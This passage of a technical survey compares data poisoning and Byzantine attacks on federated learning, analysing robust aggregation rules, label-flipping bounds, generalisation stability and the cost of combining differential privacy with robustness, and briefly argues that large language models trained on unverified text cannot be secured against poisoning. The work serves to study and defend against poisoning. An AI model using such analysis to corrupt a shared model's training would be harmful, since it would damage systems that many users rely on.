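The theory assumes convexity, so it does not cover training a whole neural network. Neural networks also lack a unique preferred model, since swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function. The theory can still apply to the last layer if the earlier layers stay fixed, and Farhadkhani and colleagues successfully attacked a model trained this way on CIFAR-10. To do the same with poisoned data, an attacker would have to produce inputs that the fixed layers map to chosen vectors.

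### Poisoning against robust aggregation

In the 2022 system, the server adds up the users' gradients. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study servers that use robust rules instead. They assume that the squared norm of the gradient of the average honest loss is at least 2μ times the amount by which that loss exceeds its minimum. Strongly convex losses satisfy this condition, and so do some non-convex ones.

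They prove that poisoned data from f workers is enough to force an excess loss of order (f/n)·G²/μ on any gradient-based algorithm. The trimmed mean, applied to running averages of the workers' gradients, keeps the excess loss to this order even against Byzantine workers.

The lower bound uses the same kind of argument as the 2023 lower bounds. If f workers have data at a distant point, the server cannot determine whether they are poisoned or honest.

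The floor and the guarantee match only up to a constant factor. When attackers are few, the floor is about ¼·(f/n)·G²/μ and the guarantee for the trimmed mean is about 27·(f/n)·G²/μ. With exact gradients, the bound from the previous section lowers the guarantee's constant from 27 to about 3. Byzantine workers could therefore still do up to 12 times as much damage as poisoners.

Poisoning also slows training. If σ² bounds the variance of the gradients within a worker's data, reaching an accuracy of ε beyond the unavoidable error takes at least on the order of

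(1 + f)/n · σ²/(με)

rounds, plus a term that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Ten poisoned workers among 100 thus make this bound about as high as it would be with nine honest workers and no attackers. The robust algorithm matches the bound when L/μ, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to μ, stays below a constant.

Corruption can also be spread across workers. If f workers are wholly poisoned and b of the m data points on every other worker are corrupted, the unavoidable error is of order (f/n)·G²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ. An algorithm achieves this order by having each worker trim the gradients of its own data points before the server trims the workers' results.

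For the same share of corrupted data, poisoning all the data of some workers does more harm than poisoning part of every worker's data when G² is larger than σ². Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore consider fully poisoned workers the greater threat when data are heterogeneous. If workers hold similar but noisy data, partial poisoning does more harm.

### When the plain mean does better

A poisoner in the 2024 analysis can choose any data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) restricts the attacker to changing labels, as when a user marks spam as legitimate mail. The features stay intact, which limits how far the poisoned gradients can deviate.

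Suppose f of the n workers are poisoned, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. The plain mean of all n gradients differs from the honest average by at most (f/n)·A, so its squared error is at most (f/n)²·A². Peng and colleagues compare A with ξ, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. They prove that no algorithm without access to the workers' identities can guarantee a squared gradient norm below the order of (f/n)²·min(A², ξ²). So if A is at most of the same order as ξ, the mean is order-optimal for any share of poisoned workers. The guarantees for robust rules weaken as that share grows, and the trimmed mean's guarantee fails when it reaches one half.

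Whether this condition holds depends on the data. For softmax regression, a linear classification method, Peng and colleagues show that A cannot exceed a bound set by the size of the features. When each honest worker holds data from a single class and no two honest workers share a class, ξ is of the same order as that bound, provided that honest and poisoned workers have features of similar size. When the data is identically distributed, ξ is small and the condition can fail.

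The experiments fit this account. Peng and colleagues tested two kinds of label flipping on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one of 10 workers poisoned. When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate of the rules they compared, although the attacks still reduced its accuracy. When they divided MNIST evenly at random and trained a softmax classifier, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules.

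They also varied the probability of flipping each label and the Dirichlet parameter (smaller values make the data more uneven). At a parameter of 0.01, the mean was the best rule at every flipping probability. At 0.03, it was best up to a probability of 0.8. The mean probably did best because a rule that suppresses unusual workers also suppresses the only honest worker with a given digit.

This does not contradict the 2022 experiment, in which one poisoner ruined a system based on averaging, because that poisoner had two abilities that label flipping does not allow. It could choose the images as well as the labels, and it could train a local model whose pull grew with its distance.

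Peng and colleagues' result is also consistent with the 2024 lower bound. In that bound's hardest case, the outlying gradients lie so far out that ξ² is about G²·n/f when attackers are few. Peng and colleagues' (f/n)²·ξ² then equals (f/n)·G², which matches the 2024 bound except for the factor 1/μ that converts squared gradients into excess loss. In practice, an operator needs to be sure that attackers will change only labels, because if they can also submit arbitrary inputs, there may be no useful bound on A or on the error of the mean.

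Shejwalkar and colleagues had also found that the plain mean was robust in production systems, but Peng and colleagues note that that study considered poisoning of less than 0.1% of workers.

### Errors on unseen data

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares poisoned data and arbitrary messages by their effect on generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on unseen data and its loss on the honest training data. The paper bounds this error using uniform stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest training example changes the resulting model's expected loss on any data point by at most ε. The expected generalisation error is then also at most ε.

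They analyse gradient descent with SMEA, which averages the n − f vectors whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. For convex losses whose gradients have length at most 1, and with m examples per honest worker, the instability after T rounds with step size γ under poisoning is at most

2γT · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)).

The second term is the instability of ordinary averaging without attackers. The first term does not shrink as workers collect more data, because a single example can change which workers the rule selects. Suppose three workers have gradients 0, −1 and 0.999, and f = 1. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.999. If changing one example moves the first gradient slightly below 0, SMEA averages the first and second gradients instead, and the model moves in the opposite direction.

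Byzantine workers have two further advantages: they can send vectors longer than any real gradient, and they can react to what they observe. Suppose 7 of 15 workers are Byzantine, and four of the honest workers have gradient 1 while the other four have gradient −1. If all seven attackers send about 2.5, the eight most tightly grouped vectors are theirs and one honest 1. SMEA averages these eight and returns about 2.3, although the honest average is 0.

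In the proof, the attackers also watch for a change in a single honest example. If they see one, they switch to values so extreme that SMEA discards them, and the model's parameters hardly change. As a result, two almost identical datasets produce very different models. A poisoner cannot do this because it must commit to its data before training and its gradients stay within the normal length.

For f ≥ n/3, Boudou and colleagues prove that the extra instability under Byzantine attack is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). When f/n stays a fixed distance below one half, they summarise this as √(f/(n − f)), compared with f/(n − f) under poisoning. The table omits the constant factors.

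| Attackers | Poisoning: f/(n − f) | Byzantine, away from one half: √(f/(n − f)) | Byzantine, general: √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 6 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 7 of 15 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 500 of 1,001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22 |

The theorem establishes a smaller gap than the square root suggests. When at least a third of the workers are attackers, f/(n − f) lies between one half and one, so taking its square root changes it by a factor of at most 1.41. The two threats differ in order of magnitude only when attackers approach half of all workers. Below one third, Boudou and colleagues have not proved such a difference, and they conjecture that only a constant factor separates the two threats for gradient descent with SMEA.

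The experiment used 15 workers with one data point each, a one-parameter model, and five rounds of training. For every f from 1 to 7, a tailored Byzantine attack caused a much larger generalisation error than the worst-case poisoning. This confirms that a gap can exist when f is below one third of the workers, but the setting was designed to produce one. The generalisation error in this setting is also only 1/(4(n − f)) of the instability, so the errors under both threats can be small even when the ratio between them is large.

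Boudou and colleagues cite earlier experiments on realistic datasets in which Byzantine attacks reduced test accuracy more than label flipping did. Test accuracy also depends on how well training went, so those results do not show the effect on generalisation alone.

The 2026 theorem is compatible with the 2024 one. In the main 2024 analysis, honest workers draw fresh data in every round, so the error bound already applies to unseen data. Boudou and colleagues fix the datasets in advance, as most real training does. Their result rules out a broad reading of the 2022 title, because poisoned data and arbitrary messages are not equivalent threats in general under robust aggregation with finite datasets.

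The difference also suggests a defence in which workers use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they computed their gradients from a dataset they had committed to, without revealing it. Byzantine workers could then only poison their data, but the server would still need a robust rule against poisoning.

### Large language models

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) extend the pessimistic results to models trained on text from millions of unverified users. They argue that training such a model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating a high-dimensional mean from partly corrupted data, where the unavoidable error grows with the heterogeneity of the data. This is an argument by analogy, not a theorem about language models. The losses of language models don't meet the convexity assumption of 2022, and no one has proved that they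 meet the weaker condition of 2024.

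## What privacy adds to the cost of robustness

Workers in federated learning keep their data, but the gradients they send can reveal it, sometimes well enough for an observer to reconstruct individual data points. Most of the work below therefore assumes an honest-but-curious server, which runs the training correctly but may try to learn about the workers' data from their messages, so each worker has to protect its messages before sending them.

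The standard protection is differential privacy. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one data point and any set O of outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, replacing one data point raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%.

In training, workers usually achieve this by clipping and adding noise. A worker shortens every gradient to a maximum length, say 1, and averages the gradients of a batch of b data points. Replacing one point then moves the average by at most 2/b. To hide a change of that size for one round, the worker adds Gaussian noise to each of the d coordinates, with standard deviation

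s = (2/(bε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

The same noise hides attackers. Its length is about s√d, so it grows with the number of parameters d, while the gradient is never longer than 1. With b = 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise is about 3.5 times as long as the longest possible gradient in a model with 69 parameters, and 134 times as long in one with 100,000. Honest workers' vectors then lie far apart even if all workers hold similar data, so a robust rule can no longer recognise a harmful vector by its distance from the others.

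### The 2021 incompatibility result

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied training in which workers add this noise and the server applies an existing robust rule. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, computes each gradient on a random batch. The known guarantees for such rules required the standard deviation of the honest vectors to be at most k times the length of the true gradient. For minimum-diameter averaging, k = (n − f)/(√8·f), or about 3.2 when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. In the example above, the noise alone violates this condition even for a model with 69 parameters.

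In general, the condition can hold for minimum-diameter averaging only if the fraction of Byzantine workers, f/n, is at most of order b/(√d + b), where b is the batch size and d is the number of parameters. For b = 50, this expression is about 0.14 at d = 100,000 and 0.005 at d = 100 million. The paper's full formula includes constants that make the limit much stricter. With ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, at most 0.5% of workers can be Byzantine in the smaller model and 0.017% in the larger one. Krum and the median need a batch size of order √(nd). Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that combining the two protections was impractical for large models. They estimated that minimum-diameter averaging would need batches of more than 5,000 for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters.

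Guerraoui and colleagues tested a 69-parameter classifier with 11 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. At a batch size of 10, the privacy noise alone did serious harm. At 50, training withstood either the noise or the attacks, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. At 500, it withstood both together. They therefore described privacy and robustness as hard to reconcile in practice, but not strictly incompatible.

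Their condition was also only sufficient, as they acknowledged, so a rule that fails it may still work. They used it because no other test was available. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum while the noise stays the same, so the condition eventually fails even when the model is good. It also applies to each round separately, although noise partly cancels over many rounds. If workers send running averages of their gradients (momentum) with a coefficient of 0.99, the standard deviation of the noise falls about 14-fold.

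In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues dropped the 2021 criterion as too restrictive, citing work by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. They also extended the privacy budget ε to cover all of a worker's messages throughout training. In 2021, ε applied to a single round, so the overall guarantee weakened as training went on.

### Three sources of error

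Suppose each worker holds m data points, and let ρ be the expected amount by which the average honest loss of the final model exceeds its minimum. Allouah and colleagues state that every private and robust algorithm has, up to constants and logarithms, an error of at least

ρ ≳ d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + (f/n)·G².

The first term is the error that privacy adds when there are no attackers. The second is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness, and the third is the heterogeneity floor from the earlier sections.

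To prove the first term, they run the algorithm on n copies of one dataset. Querying the same data n times raises the total privacy budget to about ε√n, and a known limit for a single private dataset then gives d/(ε²nm²). This argument works only if the total budget stays below 1, so they assume ε ≤ 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))). For n = 20 and m = 1,000, ε must be below about 0.015, far less than the 0.19 to 1.14 in their experiments. They note that a different version of the proof would remove the restriction but weaken the bound, for instance by a factor of log m.

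The proof of the interaction term uses data points that are all +1 or −1. Worker 1 holds any mix of the two, f workers hold only −1, and the other n − f − 1 hold only +1. The honest group could be worker 1 and everyone with only +1, or it could be worker 1, the f workers with only −1, and enough of the others to make up n − f. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, so its answer must be good in both. Allouah and colleagues argue that the answer must then also estimate the average of worker 1's data, with a squared error at most of order ρ·(n − f)/(f + 1). Under privacy, the squared error of such an estimate from m values is at least of order 1/(ε²m²). Combining the two bounds gives ρ ≳ f/(nε²m²).

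This proof does not establish the term, because it relies on two bounds on ρ that contradict each other for every f ≥ 1. The limit on private estimates applies only to fairly accurate algorithms, so Allouah and colleagues assume ρ ≤ (f + 1)/(100(n − f)). Another step uses the heterogeneity floor, which they prove in the form ρ ≥ f·G²/(16(n − 2f)), with G = 1. For n = 20 and f = 4, ρ would have to be at most 0.0031 and at least 0.021. The combined theorem assumes G ≥ 1, so it has the same problem, and no algorithm satisfies its assumptions if there is an attacker.

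This does not affect the separate proofs for the error that privacy adds without attackers and the minimum error caused by heterogeneity. Independent work also provides evidence that privacy and robustness can conflict. According to Allouah and colleagues, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2021) and Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) proved comparable bounds for estimating discrete distributions when each worker holds one data point and answers one query. For general learning, the interaction term still appears in the error bound of a known algorithm, but the 2023 proof does not show that it is unavoidable.

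### How SMEA keeps the interaction small

In each round of that algorithm, every honest worker clips the gradients of a random batch, averages them, adds Gaussian noise, and uses the result to update its momentum. The workers send their momentum vectors to the server, which uses SMEA to average the n − f vectors with the smallest maximum spread.

The analysis uses a stricter robustness criterion than the (f, κ)-robustness of 2023's *Fixing by Mixing*. The squared error must be at most κ times the largest eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they differ most. The older criterion uses the total variance over all directions. SMEA satisfies the stricter one with

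κ = 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²,

which is of order f/n when attackers stay well below half of the workers.

The difference matters because privacy noise is spread across all directions. If its variance is s² per coordinate, the total variance is ds², whereas the largest eigenvalue is only of order s²(1 + d/h). To keep the total privacy budget fixed over T rounds, s² must be proportional to T/(ε²m²). For strongly convex losses, the effect of noise on the final error shrinks like 1/T, so T cancels. With SMEA, the 1 in (1 + d/h) gives the interaction term f/(nε²m²). The d/h gives a term at most about as large as the privacy term, so it does not change the order of the total. With the median or the trimmed mean, the interaction term in the guarantee is d times larger.

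The table shows the terms for n = 20, f = 4, m = 1,000, ε = 1 and G = 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Parameters (d) | Privacy | Interaction, SMEA | Interaction, older rules | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 0.0000035 | 0.0000002 | 0.000014 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 5 | 0.0000002 | 20 | 0.2 |

With SMEA, the privacy term is d/f times the interaction term, so the interaction hardly matters for a large model. With older rules, the interaction term is f times the privacy term at any model size. SMEA therefore reduces the total error from noise by a factor of order f, which is valuable with many attackers but makes little difference with one.

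Allouah and colleagues' upper bound matches the lower bound only in how it scales, though they call it tight. For the squared loss used to prove the lower bound, with n = 20 and f = 4, the heterogeneity part of the guarantee is about 850·G², while the proven lower bound is 0.021·G². For non-convex losses, they prove only an upper bound.

SMEA is also slow. With 20 workers and 4 attackers, the server has to examine 4,845 subsets in every round, and with 50 workers and 10 attackers, about 10 billion. According to Allouah and colleagues, each subset takes on the order of d³ operations. The server could avoid this cubic growth by computing the same eigenvalue from the inner products between the vectors, but it would still have to examine the same number of subsets.

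The experiments used the same 69-parameter task as in 2021, with 7 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, so SMEA had only 35 subsets to check. Under four attacks, accuracy was around 80% for ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% for ε = 0.19. This is encouraging for such a high share of attackers, but the model was too small to test how well the method works with many parameters.

### When the server is trusted

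Whether privacy and robustness conflict depends on who adds the noise. If the workers trust the server, they can send exact gradients, and the server can filter them and then add noise only to the result. Allouah and colleagues point out that Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, found that in this setting each property makes the other easier to achieve. A private algorithm's output barely depends on any single input, which also limits the effect of a few corrupted inputs. Similarly, a robust estimate moves little when one input changes, so the server needs less noise to hide the change.

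When the server is curious, workers have to add noise before anyone can filter out attackers. Whether privacy and robustness then conflict depends on what the attackers can do. Allouah and colleagues cite a result by Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) that the two do not interact if attackers corrupt their data but still add noise as the protocol requires. The extra error therefore comes from Byzantine workers, who can skip the noise and send any vector, so data poisoning is again the weaker threat.

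### Noise that cancels

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, propose a compromise between trusting the server and trusting nobody. Before training, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed through one round of encrypted messages. In every round, both workers generate the same noise vector from their seed, and one adds it to its gradient while the other subtracts it. The server receives only gradients masked by heavy noise, but the shared noise cancels when the server adds them up. Each worker also adds a little independent noise, in case attackers reveal their seeds to the server.

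Attackers can prevent some of the noise from cancelling, and so can a robust rule that discards honest vectors. The method, CafCor, therefore needs an aggregation rule that tolerates large noise. SMEA would be too slow, so Allouah and colleagues designed a filter called CAF:

1. Give every vector a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the vectors differ most.
3. Reduce each vector's weight according to its squared distance from the mean in that direction. The furthest vector's weight drops to zero.
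4. Repeat until the total weight is below n − 2f, then output the mean from the round with the smallest maximum spread.

CAF takes at most about 2f rounds. With 50 workers and 10 attackers, that is about 20 rounds, while SMEA has to search 10 billion subsets, and CAF's κ is only 1.5 times SMEA's.

CafCor's privacy guarantee covers a worker's whole dataset, not just one data point, so m does not appear in its error rates. The table compares the part of the error that comes from noise. The first and last rows give the optimal rates without attackers.

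| Privacy model | Order of the error | Relative size for n = 100, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor, attackers collude with the server | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 6 |
| No trust, independent noise only | d/(nε²) | 100 |

CafCor is thus nearly as accurate as training with a trusted server when attackers are few. If attackers make up a fixed share of the workers, its error is of the same order as with independent noise, though about ten times smaller when that share is 10%. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could do better under the same assumptions.

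The main experiment used 100 workers to train a network with 431,080 parameters on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. With 5 attackers who kept their seeds secret from the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers shared their seeds, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on MNIST and hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. With independent noise, accuracy generally stayed below about 30%, even without attackers.

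The privacy guarantee in these runs was formally weak, even considering that a whole dataset is harder to protect than one point. ε ranged from 26.4 to 39.6, and even the smallest value allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of nearly 300 billion. The honest workers in this experiment also held similar data. In a separate test with heterogeneous data, CAF handled noise much better than the median or the trimmed mean, but that test assumed a trusted server, so it did not test the cancelling noise.

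In the position paper *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan argue that no system can offer full privacy, robustness and efficiency at once against worst-case attackers. They recommend that designers state which of the three they relax, for example by trusting an intermediary that shuffles the messages. They first posted the paper in 2023 and later revised it to cover CAF, citing as part of their evidence that CAF's running time grows with d³. The basic version does scale this way, but the CafCor experiments used a faster variant whose time grows only as fnd·log d, so running time is a weaker objection to CAF than they suggest.

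Encryption is another option, since a server can compute on encrypted gradients without reading them. Allouah and colleagues cite a system by Choffrut and colleagues (2024) that computes the trimmed mean this way. With 9 workers and 713,000 parameters, one aggregation took more than two minutes, 110 times as long as encrypted averaging without robustness. Using only a sample of the workers reduced this to 39 seconds. Encrypted messages don't need added noise, but the finished model can still reveal training data, so a released model may still need some noise.

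### More noise can help on unseen data

The three-term bound concerns the loss on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) find that as privacy noise increases, the generalisation error first grows and then shrinks.

They again bound this error through uniform stability. For convex losses, gradients of length at most 1 and step size γ, the instability after T rounds is, up to constants, at most

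2γT · (1/((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ·s·√(1 + d/(n − f))).

The last term grows with the noise s and vanishes without attackers. The noise makes the honest vectors vary more, which lets a Byzantine worker push the aggregate further before the rule rejects its vector.

This damage depends on what the attackers can detect. In the worst case from the previous section, they react to a change in a single honest example. Strong noise hides that change from them. Differential privacy then limits the instability to e^ε − 1 + δ times the largest possible loss, whatever the attackers do. At ε = 0.1 this limit is about a tenth of the largest loss, but at ε = 1 it exceeds the largest loss, so the limit is no longer useful. Boudou and colleagues place the turning point at the privacy level where attackers begin to have a real chance of telling whether a given data point was used in training.

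Strong noise can reduce the generalisation error without improving the model, because it also raises the training loss. With enough noise, the model hardly depends on the data, so it performs about equally badly on training examples and new ones.

For weak privacy, Boudou and colleagues also prove a lower bound, showing that the harmful effect of noise is real for gradient descent with SMEA. The bound applies when attackers make up less than a third of the workers and ε is at least of order √ln(1/δ), which is about 3.7 for δ = 10⁻⁶. It also requires the number of parameters to be roughly proportional to the number of honest workers, which excludes most neural networks.
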